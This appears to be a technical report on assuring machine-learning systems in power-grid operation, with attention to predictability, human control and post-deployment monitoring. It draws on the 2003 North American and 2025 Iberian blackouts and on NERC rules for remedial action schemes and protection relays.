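# Assurance of AI in safety-critical power systems: predictability, human control and monitoring over the life cycle

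## How electricity networks are controlled and what assurance of AI must show

In safety engineering, assurance is confidence, justified by evidence and argument, that a system will behave acceptably in a stated use. Builders of aircraft and nuclear plants have long had to provide it before their equipment enters service. Electricity networks need it too, because one wrong action can injure a line worker, wreck a transformer or black out a region. The companies that run these networks now use machine learning, which is software that derives its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Most of this software forecasts or advises, but some already sends commands to equipment. The evidence needed to justify relying on it depends on its role in controlling the network and on how much time people have to correct a mistake.

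### Balance, limits and the N-1 rule

An electricity network stores almost no energy in its wires, so generators must produce at every moment what customers consume, plus losses. *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), a training text from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North America, compares an interconnected network to one large machine. Frequency is the speed of that machine, 60 cycles per second (hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe. It rises when there is surplus supply and falls when a power station is lost. Small deviations happen all the time and do no harm, but a large one can damage equipment, so protective devices disconnect generators. If frequency is already low, losing their supply lowers it further and can cause the network to collapse.

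Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current, is controlled more locally because it depends on reactive power, which travels poorly over long distances. Reactive power sustains the magnetic and electric fields in motors and lines but does no useful work, and operators balance it to hold voltage steady. Low voltage makes many motors draw more current, which lowers the voltage further, while excessively high voltage strains insulation. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official report on the 2003 North American blackout, lists seven concepts behind the reliability standards. They include balancing reactive power, balancing generation with demand, keeping lines below their heating limits and keeping the system stable.

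Another of the seven is the N-1 rule, which requires the network to survive the loss of any single major element. Suppose two parallel lines, each able to carry 100 megawatts (MW), link a power station to a city. If one fails, its share of the power moves onto the other at once, so the operator may send only 100 MW in total, even though the two lines together could carry 200 MW. At 150 MW, customers would notice no problem until one line failed and the other was overloaded.

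A current British case shows how hard it is to detect a thin safety margin from outside. On December 3, 2026, the energy minister, Michael Shanks, told Parliament that the usual safety margin against very unlikely failures may have fallen short during the June heatwave, as Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Βρετανία* (2026) reported. An earlier ministerial assurance had relied on the system operator's own assessment. No customer had lost supply, according to Ofgem's *Review and investigation of energy system operation during extreme heat*. In that document, the British regulator ordered an analysis of whether the operator had kept to the security standards and whether control-room records were good enough to tell. An uninterrupted supply is weak evidence that a network was secure, and a record without failures is similarly weak evidence for software if conditions never tested it.

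### How a control room knows the state of the network

Operators have to compute N-1 security because they cannot observe it directly. They do this with software called an energy management system. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations* describes the system's main purpose as keeping operators aware of the situation and letting them control devices remotely. The system collects readings from meters and circuit breakers, typically every two to six seconds. Some readings are late, wrong or missing.

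A program called the state estimator reconciles them. It searches for the set of voltages across the network, written x, that best fits all the readings together, usually by minimising

J(x) = Σ [(zᵢ − hᵢ(x)) / σᵢ]²

Here zᵢ is a meter's reading, hᵢ(x) is the value calculated for that reading from circuit laws if the voltages were x, and σᵢ is the meter's typical error. The fit therefore gives more weight to accurate meters. A reading that stays far from its fitted value probably comes from a faulty meter, and the program can discard it. Contingency analysis then uses the fitted state to simulate the loss of each major element in turn, and lists the losses that would overload equipment or push voltages outside their limits.

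The method depends on the model behind h being correct. If the model shows a breaker as closed when it is open, the estimator may produce no solution, or a plausible but wrong one. Conventional software also fails. NERC analysed 521 events, reported voluntarily between October 2013 and April 2019, in which companies lost functions of their energy management systems. Control rooms already need procedures for working without a tool that operators normally trust.

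### Four layers of control

Control of a network falls into layers according to the time available.

| Layer | Time available | What acts | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Milliseconds | Relays detect a fault and open circuit breakers | Choose the settings beforehand |
| Automatic frequency control | Under a second to several minutes | Governors on generators, then central control software | Supervise, and adjust by hand in the slower part |
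| Operation | Minutes | Control-room staff call on reserves, reroute power or order disconnections | Decide |
| Planning | Hours to years | Staff schedule generators and maintenance, study new connections, design reinforcements | Decide, with time for review |

When a network loses a large generator, the faster layers of control respond in sequence. In the first seconds, the spinning masses of the remaining generators give up some of their energy, which slows the fall in frequency. Governors, which NERC likens to cruise control in a car, then raise the generators' output. A typical governor setting would use a generator's full capacity to counter a deviation of 3 hertz, so a dip of 0.03 hertz raises output by 1 percent of capacity. Governors stop the fall but do not return frequency to normal. If they fail to stop it, under-frequency relays cut off blocks of customers within seconds or less.

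Over the next one to ten minutes, automatic generation control restores the balance. Leaving out small corrections, it computes for each control area

area control error = (actual − scheduled net export) − 10B × (actual − scheduled frequency)

where B, a negative number in megawatts per tenth of a hertz, expresses the area's duty to support the common frequency. In NERC's example an area that should import 300 MW is importing 310 MW, the frequency is 60.01 hertz and B is −50. The error is −10 + 5 = −5 MW, so the area should be generating 5 MW more. Any engineer can redo that sum by hand. A controller that has learned its rule from data offers no such check, and something else has to stand in for it.

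### Where AI sits today

CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, surveyed 109 participants in 26 countries in late 2022 and early 2023 for *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*. Fifty-eight of the participants were system operators. The working group picked five uses of machine learning for closer study: renewable forecasting, assessment of the network's stability, alarm handling, visual inspection and congestion management. For safety, it helps to sort such systems by how their output is used.

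A forecasting system predicts a quantity but does not act on it. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two such systems in use at ERCOT, the operator that handles about 90 percent of Texan demand. One predicts how much charge the state's batteries will hold, and the other predicts the consumption of large customers with flexible demand. Both forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead by averaging the results of seven models, and a neural network adds a further forecast for some extreme weather. Forecasting systems cannot open a breaker, but their output can still affect the physical network fairly directly. *Dynamic Reserve* (Ghesmati, Tsai and Wang, 2026) describes machine-learning forecasts of uncertainty at MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States. These forecasts help set how much reserve the electricity market must procure, so the amount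 of spare generation ready the next day depends partly on a model. The British operator, NESO, has built models for the same purpose.

Advisory tools recommend an action, and a person carries it out. GridOptions, a tool in the control room of the Dutch-German transmission operator TenneT, looks for ways to reconnect lines at substations so that power takes a less congested path. According to *GridOptions Tool*, it offers several strategies, each with a different compromise between physical security and complexity. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* classes it among tools that remain in "assistance mode", giving context and recommendations. China Daily (2025) reported that a "virtual chief dispatcher" at the State Grid company in Jiaxing, China, helped a human dispatcher deal with a tripped circuit. It raises alerts and also sends out work orders automatically. The distinction between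 advising and acting is less clear in this case because, although an adviser affects the network only through people, those who receive a work order tend to act on it.

A controller sends commands itself. In Xinchang County, also in eastern China, solar output surged on June 12, 2026 and power began to flow backwards through the local network. A dispatch system trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards, ordered hydropower units to stop and changed the configuration of two 35-kilovolt and three 10-kilovolt lines. Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) puts the rise in local use of renewable energy since the pilot began at 32 percent. It gives no count of wrong commands and describes no step at which a human approved the system's commands. The pilot covers local distribution in one county,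 well below the bulk power system, but it shows that a learned system can change a physical network today.

Controllers can also adjust electricity demand. *UK Trial Demonstrates Data Centers Can Adjust Electricity Demand Using AI Technology* (T&D World, 2026) describes a London trial in which software cut a computing cluster's consumption by about 30 percent within 30 seconds. The trial used a real cluster of 96 processors, but the more than 200 grid emergencies were simulated.

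Agents, usually built on language models, plan a series of steps and call other software to carry them out. (Xinhua also calls the Xinchang system an agent, but by the definitions used here it is a controller.) China Southern Power Grid (2026) demonstrated an agent that drafts a plan for a distribution network, including a risk assessment, in ten minutes. It works in the planning layer, where engineers have time to check a draft. Whether an agent can change the physical network depends entirely on the tools its owner connects. An agent that can only write reports would gain that ability if its owner gave it access to a switching command.

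Planning is also where demand for speed is greatest. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for studies of new grid connections. In POWER Magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory says that operators examine a handful of scenarios when billions are plausible, and that learned models can run some studies up to a thousand times faster. Errors in planning cause harm slowly, through a needed line that was never built or a limit set too high. None of these examples uses a learned model in the millisecond layer, which controls whether a relay trips.

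### Assurance and the safety case

Assurance usually takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. The argument breaks a main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For a model that sets reserve, the main claim might be that customers are no more likely to be forcibly disconnected than under the method it replaces. The smaller claims would cover the model's errors on stressed days, what happens when its input data fail, and who can override it. Each claim holds only within an operating domain, the range of conditions for which engineers designed and tested the system. If a system performs a safety function, an action that brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there, standards may also require one of four grades of reliability, called safety integrity levels.

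A safety case lets critics identify the step they dispute. They may accept the accuracy figures, for example, but reject the inference from accuracy to safety. Much research leaves out that inference. In *Safety Assurance of AI-Enabled Power Cyber-Physical Systems*, Xie (2026) finds that studies of AI in power systems still rely heavily on offline accuracy and limited simulations. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) treat assurance as a property of the deployed system together with its surroundings, so good model quality alone cannot establish it. Their argument is conceptual, concerns generative AI and is not supported by a field trial, but it fits an electricity network, where every action changes the conditions for the next. Any AI system used in such a network must therefore be predictable, subject to human control and monitored.

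### Predictability

People use the word for at least four properties, and a system can have one without the others.

- Repeatability: the same input gives the same output.
- Bounded output: someone has proved that the output stays within stated limits for a stated range of inputs.
- A known failure rate: tests or experience show how often the system fails, though not when.
- Anticipation: a trained person can tell roughly what the system will do next.

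It is easy to see that the area control error has the first and last of these properties. A neural network with fixed weights is normally repeatable too, but a slight change in its input may cause an unexpected jump in its output. Writing about the largest American grid operator in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*, Walter, Cabezas and colleagues (2024) say that AI outputs are hard to explain because no discrete code produces deterministic results. That conflates two properties, because making a model repeatable would help engineers replay an incident but would not help the operator anticipate it. Language models often lack repeatability as well, since they commonly pick words partly at random, and ERCOT gives their probabilistic nature as one reason they are not reliable enough for critical applications. Even so, a simple check that rejects any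 command outside a safe range can limit what such a model does to the network.

Showing that a system rarely fails takes more data than most people would expect. If a system runs for n independent trials without failing, and future conditions resemble those of the trials, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. A thousand days without a failure are therefore still consistent with a failure rate of 0.3 percent a day, or about one failure a year.

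### Human control

A person controls a system only if they have the authority to refuse or reverse its actions, the information to judge them, the time to respond and the skill to take over. Protection systems act too fast for people to intervene, so people control them by choosing and testing their settings in advance. Control-room operators can have all four, but they may lack any of them.

In 2022, a violent windstorm left PJM with 16 transmission outages, 10 contingencies to guard against and several limits under threat at once. Its tools suited problems with one contingency and one limit. Researchers later developed a method, partly based on machine learning, for deciding which customers to disconnect in such a situation, and it passed their tests. Walter and colleagues report that an internal discussion at PJM concluded that an operator would still have to verify the plan before it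 went out. The operator would therefore have the final say, but it remains unclear how they would check, in the minutes available, a calculation too complicated for the existing tools. An approval button alone would not give the operator control, especially given automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

### Monitoring

Monitoring after deployment requires a measured quantity, a threshold and an action to take when the measurement crosses the threshold. PJM has described two projects that lacked a defined action. In one, it built software to flag unusual bids in one of its markets, with dashboards for analysts, but had no dedicated staff to watch them and no procedure for responding to a flag. The other could show a storm crossing the region as a trail of anomalies in the demand data, but staff could not tell from the display what to do, and PJM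 dropped the project.

Dai and colleagues would add a named person responsible for the response, and PJM's experience supports them. The records also have to exist, and an expert quoted in Wilden's *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (2026) said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why. Such a utility might notice that something had gone wrong but be unable to find out whether the model caused it. It would also struggle to detect drift, the loss of accuracy that occurs as real conditions diverge from a model's training data.

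### Why average error misleads

Companies most often measure a model's average error, which can be very low even when the model is unsafe to rely on. Suppose a network's largest generator produces 1,000 MW, so the N-1 rule requires at least 1,000 MW of spare supply, and the demand forecast is 1,200 MW too low. On an ordinary day with 3,000 MW to spare, 1,800 MW remain and the error costs some money. On a day when reserve is scarce, with 1,500 MW to spare, only 300 MW remain. Customers still have power, but the network no longer meets the rule. If the largest generator then fails, the network will be 700 MW short and relays will start cutting off customers.

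Suppose a company is comparing two models over a year. Model A is wrong by 300 MW on 364 days and by 1,200 MW on the scarce day. Its average error is about 302 MW, because one dangerous day barely changes the average. Model B is wrong by 450 MW every day, so its average error is about 50% higher. On the scarce day, B's error leaves 1,050 MW and the network stays secure, but a company that chose by average error would choose A.

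Real margins can be just as tight. For the morning of November 9, 2026, NESO forecast that Britain's spare capacity would be 1,388 MW below the level it wanted, according to Eastern Eye's *Why did Britain's grid operator make a rare call for extra power*. NESO issued a notice asking the market for more capacity, revised the shortfall to 500 MW and then 200 MW, and cancelled the notice shortly after 9 a.m. The notice was precautionary and customers were never at risk, but a forecast error of a few hundred megawatts matters far more on such a morning than in a mild week. Days with scarce capacity also tend to have unusual weather, which means a model's training data contain few examples of them.

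A safety test would therefore report errors on scarce days separately, but there are few such days to test on. At five a year, three years of records contain only fifteen. A model that made no dangerous errors on those fifteen days could still, at the same 95 percent confidence, make one on nearly one scarce day in five.

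## Two blackouts: North America in 2003 and Iberia in 2025

AI played no part in the North American blackout of 2003 or the Iberian blackout of 2025. In Ohio in 2003, control-room staff had about an hour in which they might have prevented the collapse, but their software had stopped alerting them to what was happening. In Spain in 2025, the network broke away from the rest of Europe within half a minute of the first large loss of generation, too fast for anyone to intervene. Any AI system in a control room would face one of these two situations.

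### August 14, 2003: an hour without alarms

The North American blackout began shortly after 4 p.m. and affected an estimated 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) puts the lost demand at 61,800 MW, while NERC's *Technical Analysis of the August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) gives more than 70,000 MW. The blackout started in northern Ohio, on the network of the utility FirstEnergy. MISO was FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, the organisation that watches a wider region and warns utilities of danger.

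MISO lost its early-warning tools first. At about 12:15 its state estimator produced a solution with unacceptably large errors, because its model showed an out-of-service line as in service. An analyst corrected the model and had good results by 13:07. He then went to lunch, having forgotten to turn the program's five-minute automatic trigger back on. Staff noticed at about 14:40 that the trigger was off. By then a second line, Stuart-Atlanta, had failed and the model was wrong again. An operator mistakenly told an engineer that this line was in service, and the engineer spent 20 minutes looking for a solution on that assumption. The tools were back in full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade. The loss of Stuart-Atlanta had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's network and contributed to the blackout only by disabling the estimator.

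The failure at FirstEnergy was harder to notice. Its alarm program stalled shortly after 14:14, while most of the energy management system went on collecting valid readings. The operators had no warning that the alarms had stopped, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. At 14:41 the server running the program failed. The system moved the program, still stalled, to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. IT staff restarted the main server at 15:08, and start-up diagnostics found every expected process running, but the alarm program was still stalled. The IT staff did not check with the control room, where nobody yet knew that the alarms had stopped.

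Meanwhile, FirstEnergy's lines were touching trees that it had allowed to grow too tall. The first of three 345-kilovolt lines tripped (was disconnected by its protection) at 15:05:41, while carrying only 44 percent of its rated load. The network then no longer met the N-1 rule, and the standards of the time gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes to restore compliance. The second line tripped at 15:32 and the third at 15:41. Their power moved onto smaller lines, which also sagged and failed. At 16:05:57 a relay disconnected a fourth large line, Sammis-Star, because the line's high current and low voltage resembled a short circuit. The cascade then spread beyond Ohio, and within about six minutes the north-eastern network had broken into separate islands.

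### Authority without information

FirstEnergy's operators had the authority, and under NERC's policies the duty, to disconnect customers to save the network. According to the Task Force, cutting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line tripped could have averted the blackout. Before 15:41, cutting 1,000 MW or less would have kept the line in service. FirstEnergy attempted neither cut, because for most of the hour its operators did not know they had an emergency.

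Other people tried to warn FirstEnergy's operators. The neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, called at 14:32 about a line that had tripped and reclosed, and called again at 15:19. FirstEnergy's operator replied that with no alarms they saw no problem. An operator at the Perry nuclear plant rang three times about voltage swings. At 15:42 a control-room staff member told the IT department, "I think we've got something seriously sick." At 15:56, staff still believed that the main losses were on their neighbour's network. They trusted the absence of alarms over reports from people who had seen the disturbance. This is automation bias, and a conventional alarm program was enough to produce it.

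Working alarms might not have been enough. FirstEnergy's contingency analysis was probably running that afternoon, but nobody consulted it. Operators kept separate handwritten logs, rarely shared what callers told them and had no simulator training for emergencies. The 1,500 MW figure comes from a simulation of the network, which doesn't show whether staff could have carried out an order to disconnect that much load in time. FirstEnergy could disconnect few customers remotely, and its usual plan involved sending people out to switch off groups of them. The operators had the authority to act and some time to do it, but they lacked information and had little of the skill needed in an emergency.

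### April 28, 2025: a collapse in seconds

The Iberian blackout struck mainland Spain and Portugal at 12:33 p.m. Spain lost all 25,638 MW of its demand and Portugal all 5,900 MW, according to Digital Substation, and restoration took up to 16 hours. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate, and the panel published its final report on March 20, 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) summarises the panel's conclusion that many factors interacted, including oscillations, weak voltage control and generators that disconnected.

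The immediate problem was excessive voltage. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which pushes voltage up. Generators can absorb reactive power, and so can shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators connect for this purpose. Spanish rules required wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. A plant that cut its output therefore absorbed less, and voltage rose. If the rise tripped another plant's overvoltage protection, the network lost that plant's absorption as well.

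In the half hour before the collapse, power and voltage swung in two episodes, the second ending at 12:22. Spanish and French operators damped the swings by connecting more lines and reducing exports, but these steps also raised the voltage, according to ENTSO-E's presentation *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors while voltage was low during the swings. At 12:32 about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected and voltages were within limits. Then several renewable plants reduced their output, and voltage began to climb. The table combines times from that presentation and from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026).

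| Time | Event | Seconds since first large trip |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, removing 355 MW of generation | 0 |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip, removing 727 MW | 19 |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces start to trip, removing 928 MW | 20 |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls and Iberia loses synchronism with the rest of Europe | 22 |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current links to France and Morocco are all open | 24 |
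| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops exporting | 27 |

Published durations of the Iberian collapse vary with the starting point. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) gives about 30 seconds, counted from the first overvoltage trips. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives less than 90 seconds, which is consistent with counting from 12:32:00, when voltages began to rise.

An operator who saw the Granada trip had 19 seconds before the next large trip. Control-room software would have collected only three to nine new sets of readings in that time. The operator would have had to recognise the danger, choose reactors and connect them by hand, and the panel found that the remaining reactors could not be connected in time. Some automatic equipment was also slow. EPRG (2026), the energy policy group at Cambridge, points out that transformers that adjust voltage have a deliberate delay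 to avoid needless operations.

An alarm on transmission voltage would not have warned of the first trip either. The Granada transformer disconnected when the voltage on its transmission side was 417.9 kilovolts, below both Spain's limit of 435 and the limit of 420 that applies elsewhere in Europe. The excess voltage was in local networks behind the connection points, where transmission operators had little visibility.

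Automatic load shedding operated as designed, but it was designed for a shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers would have relieved the overloaded lines in Ohio, but in Spain it could not correct the high voltage, and removing demand tends to unload lines and raise voltage further. Greater inertia, the resistance to changes in frequency that heavy spinning machines provide, would not have kept Iberia synchronised, according to a passage of the final report quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*. The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

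Who should have provided those reserves remains in dispute, and the panel did not assign liability. Spain's deputy prime minister, Sara Aagesen, said that earlier action on voltage could have avoided the point of no return (Balkan Green Energy News, *Spain voltage control insufficient April blackout*, 2025). The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had decided that morning, after security assessments, that it did not need to replace an unavailable generator in Andalusia for the rest of the day. In its reply to the final report, Red Eléctrica (2026) stresses that the panel did not list its scheduling of generation among the causes and that every analysis had shown the system meeting the required security criteria. If so, the studies were correct by their own criteria but still rated as secure a network that collapsed hours later, and software that reproduced them perfectly would have given the same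 result. The criteria were probably incomplete, since the panel now wants indicators that detect the risk of a rapid voltage change beforehand.

### What the rules after 2003 would catch

The investigators of the 2003 blackout urged governments to make reliability rules mandatory, and the US Congress did so in 2005. Three of NERC's standards address the failures in Ohio. TOP-001 requires each transmission operator to ensure that someone performs a real-time assessment at least every 30 minutes, covering both the network's present state and what would happen if equipment failed. TOP-010 requires procedures for judging the quality of the data and analysis behind these assessments, showing that quality to operators, and acting on problems. It also requires a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm processor fails. IRO-018 places similar duties on reliability coordinators.

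These rules would have addressed most of the software problems of 2003. MISO would have had to show its operators that the estimator's results were unusable, and FirstEnergy's staff would have learned of the alarm failure from the monitor. But a monitor that checked only whether the alarm program was running would have reported it as working after the 15:08 restart, even though it was frozen. A better monitor would send a test alarm every minute and confirm that it reached the operator's screen.

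An AI tool that keeps running but gives wrong answers is harder to catch. Suppose a utility uses a neural network to pick the 50 most dangerous of 5,000 possible equipment failures for full simulation, and the network wrongly classes a dangerous one as harmless. The alarm monitor detects no fault, and the input data are accurate. Only the rule on the quality of analysis could expose the error, and the standard lets the utility choose its own criteria. An obvious criterion for a state estimator is its mismatch with the meter readings, which is how MISO's staff found their first problem. There is no such measurement for checking the neural network's classification. The network's confidence score would not settle the matter either, because it can be high for wrong answers about conditions missing from the training data.

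The utility could simulate a random sample of the rejected cases. Simulating 100 every five minutes would give it about a 2 percent chance of finding the error each round and a 22 percent chance over an hour. After FirstEnergy lost its first line, it had an hour before the blackout became unavoidable. Simulating all 5,000 cases every 30 minutes would be much safer, because the next full run would find the error if the simulation's own model was right. But a utility that let the neural network alone perform the required assessment might satisfy the 30-minute rule while losing its independent check. The quality rules apply to tools used for real-time monitoring and assessment, so an AI adviser that only suggests switching actions could fall outside them.

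### Control during an event and control beforehand

People can control a network during an event, by watching it develop and deciding what to do, or beforehand, through the design, limits and settings that determine how equipment will respond. FirstEnergy's operators had enough time, at least in principle, to intervene during the event. Once the Granada transformer tripped, Spain could rely only on what had been designed and set beforehand.

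Many of the panel's recommendations concern controls set up before an emergency. Power Magazine lists automatic switching of shunt reactors, wind and solar plants that respond to voltage, and a 420-kilovolt operating limit for Spain. The old rules allowed up to 435 kilovolts in transient conditions but required some generators to stay connected only up to that same voltage, which left no margin. Automatic switching would take a decision away from the operator on shift, but an operator could not really make it in 19 seconds anyway. The engineers who write and test the switching rule would have more control over the outcome, much as they do with remedial action schemes, which take preset actions when defined conditions occur.

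Control exercised in advance can also fail unnoticed. In Spain, some plants had set their overvoltage protection below the required level, and some tripped with no delay. Several large conventional generators reached the required reactive output less than 75 percent of the time and paid no penalty. These faults did little visible harm until they combined on the day of the blackout. The panel therefore recommends that network companies investigate unexpected generator trips during normal operation, when a wrong setting is still easy to correct. A learned controller's small mistakes would need the same scrutiny.

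Operators in Spain had about ten minutes between the end of the oscillations at 12:22 and the first large trip at 12:32:57. They were still connecting reactors, which helped to steady the voltage until 12:32. The panel wants the remaining reactive power reserve to be visible in real time, and software that showed how little margin was left might have prompted operators to connect more reactors. An AI adviser could have done this at 12:25, when an operator would still have had time to question its advice and refuse it. By 12:33 operators would not have had time to approve each action, so only limits that engineers had set and tested beforehand could have kept an AI system under human control.

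## Protection relays and remedial action schemes: how automatic actions are approved today

Power systems already disconnect lines, generators and customers automatically, without an operator's approval. A protection relay does this for one piece of equipment, and a remedial action scheme does it for a wider area. North American rules require an outside body to review remedial action schemes before they enter service, and require owners to investigate incorrect operations of both schemes and relays. A learned function that acted on the network without an operator's approval would have to fit into these procedures, or new procedures would have to replace them.

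### Failing to act and acting wrongly

A relay can fail by not tripping during a fault or by tripping when the equipment it protects is healthy. Dependability is the certainty that a relay will act when required, and security is the certainty that it will not act otherwise. If a relay misses a fault, the fault lasts until relays farther away clear it, usually disconnecting more of the network. If it trips falsely, the network loses a healthy line. The N-1 rule makes that loss tolerable on a normal day, but not when other lines are already out.

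Making a relay more likely to trip when there is a fault usually makes it more likely to trip when there isn't one. A distance relay, common on transmission lines, divides voltage by current to get an impedance, which drops during a nearby short circuit. The relay trips when the impedance falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold detects more faults but brings the relay closer to tripping on heavy load, as the Sammis-Star relay did in 2003.

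Combining several relays changes the balance between missed faults and wrong trips. Suppose each relay misses 2 percent of the faults it should clear, trips for 2 percent of the faults outside its zone that it should ignore, and errs independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Missed faults per 10,000 | False trips per 10,000 outside faults |
|---|---|---|
| One relay | 200 | 200 |
| Two relays, either can trip | 4 | 396 |
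| Two relays, both must agree | 396 | 4 |
| Three relays, any two must agree | 12 | 12 |

Two-out-of-three voting fails only when at least two relays are wrong at the same time, which has a probability of 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.12 percent. It improves both properties but requires two more relays.

The result depends heavily on the three relays making errors independently. If a quarter of each relay's errors came from a cause common to all three, such as the same wrong setting, voting could not remove them and the figure would rise from 12 to about 57. Three copies of one neural network fed the same measurements would make the same mistakes, so voting among them would guard against little besides broken hardware.

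### How a remedial action scheme wins approval

The federal energy regulator, FERC, ruled that NERC's first standard on reviewing these schemes was unenforceable, partly because it was a "fill in the blank" standard, as Henneberg and Erwin recount in *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*. FERC approved the current version, PRC-012-2, in *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017), and it took effect in 2021. NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023) contains the requirements and guidance on them.

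One example in the guidance is a power station that sends its output through two lines, neither of which can carry it all. A scheme monitors both lines and cuts generation when either fails. Before switching the scheme on, the owner must send the regional reliability coordinator a description of the conditions it responds to, its actions, its logic and settings, the studies behind it and how the owner will test it. The coordinator has four months to reply in writing, unless the two agree on another timetable, and the owner must resolve every reliability issue the coordinator raises. NERC gave coordinators this job because they see the widest area and are less likely to have a stake in the scheme.

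The review covers two kinds of failure. In one, a component fails just when a line is lost and the scheme should act. The network must still meet the performance requirements that the scheme exists to satisfy. The owner can ensure this by duplicating components or by arming more than necessary. For example, if the scheme has to remove 300 MW, the owner can arm four 100 MW generators, so that any three are enough. In the other, a faulty component sets off the scheme although no line has failed. The network must then remain stable, without a cascade and within its equipment and voltage limits, even if all 400 MW are disconnected. The owner may use voting to prevent such operations. If the coordinator finds that a scheme could not cause or contribute to cascading or instability on the bulk power system, it can exempt the scheme from both tests by designating it "limited impact".

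A planning coordinator must evaluate each approved scheme at least every five years, because the network around it changes. The evaluation checks that the scheme still solves its problem, does not interfere with other schemes and still passes the failure tests. Demand growth alone can cause problems, since a scheme that disconnects a district will remove more load as the district grows. Texas RE (2025), the regional reliability body for Texas, gives January 1, 2026 as the initial performance date for this requirement, so there has been little time to learn from the results.

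Whenever a scheme operates, or fails to operate when expected, its owner has 120 days to analyse the event. The analysis must establish whether conditions properly triggered the scheme, whether it responded as designed, whether it solved the problem and whether it did anything harmful. The owner must also test the scheme's functions at least every six years, or every twelve for a limited-impact scheme. The owner can test the scheme in segments, and a correct operation in service counts as a test of the segments that took part. If an evaluation, an operation or a test reveals a deficiency, the owner must submit a corrective plan within six months and then carry it out.

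### Ordinary relays: investigation and maintenance

Ordinary relays do not go through this review individually. Their owners rely on established designs, and two other standards apply once the relays are in service. PRC-004 sets a 120-day period for investigating a misoperation, which can be a failure to trip, a slow trip or an unnecessary trip. PRC-005 requires maintenance of relays and supporting equipment such as batteries.

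Misoperations are fairly common. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) defines the misoperation rate as misoperations divided by all protection operations. In the last quarter of 2025, WECC, the reliability body for western North America, counted 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations, or 4.3 percent. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* puts the rate in the north-central region at nearly 6 percent in 2024, the lowest in six years. Around the Great Lakes and the mid-Atlantic, misoperations increased in 2025, and ReliabilityFirst's *2026 RF Protection Workshop Presentations* (2026) describe peer review of the reports that owners submit and tracking of repeated failures.

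The misoperation rate is a poor measure of a new kind of relay. It depends on the weather, because storms cause many faults that relays clear correctly. With twice as many operations and the same 53 misoperations, the western rate would have been 2.2 percent. The rate also gives a missed fault the same weight as an unnecessary trip. Only six of the 53 were failures to trip or slow trips during a fault, but WECC considers these more severe.

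Showing in service that a learned relay even matches that rate would take a long time. By the 3/n rule, the relay would need about 70 consecutive correct operations to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it errs less than 4.3 percent of the time. On a line with three faults a year, that would take 23 years. A manufacturer could pool records from many similar lines, but only if all the relays ran the same version of the model.

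The industry is also divided over which software the maintenance rules should cover. A draft revision of PRC-005 would have clarified that they apply to protective functions inside generator voltage regulators and other control systems. *NERC SPCWG Activities Report to ERCOT SPWG* (Ndusorouwa, 2026) reports that the draft failed with 35 percent approval and that there was still no progress as of July 2026. A learned protective function would probably run inside such a controller.

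### What AI has done in protection so far

*Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023), a survey by a working group of the IEEE Power System Relaying and Control Committee (PSRC), lists two existing applications and seven emerging ones.

The first existing application uses a neural network to detect whether an arc has gone out before a relay reconnects a line. When a fault affects only one of the line's three phases, the relay can disconnect that phase alone and reconnect it shortly afterwards. The two live phases can keep a weaker "secondary" arc burning in the meantime, and reconnection fails if the arc is still burning. The results include an arc that went out, one that lasted through the whole pause and one that re-ignited. Three such cases illustrate the method but cannot establish a failure rate. The network also operates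 only after the line has tripped, so it does not decide whether to clear the fault.

The other existing application selects settings for distance relays. An evolutionary algorithm generates many candidate settings, keeps the better ones and varies them again. The settings cover three zones ahead of the relay along the line and one behind it. After trying the algorithm on a test system, the group applied it to a real network and compared its settings for a 115-kilovolt line with conventional ones.

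Tests of the emerging applications rely heavily on simulation. In work on detecting relay misoperations, researchers trained a classifier on 3,495 simulated disturbances of seven types and tested it on 81 real events, which covered only two of those types. In another project, researchers developed a method to predict whether generators will fall out of step with each other. They tested it on a standard simulated network, including layouts absent from the training data, which helps show whether it copes with change. They also tested it on noisy measurements, but only after retraining it with noisy data, so that result is weaker evidence of how it would handle unanticipated noise.

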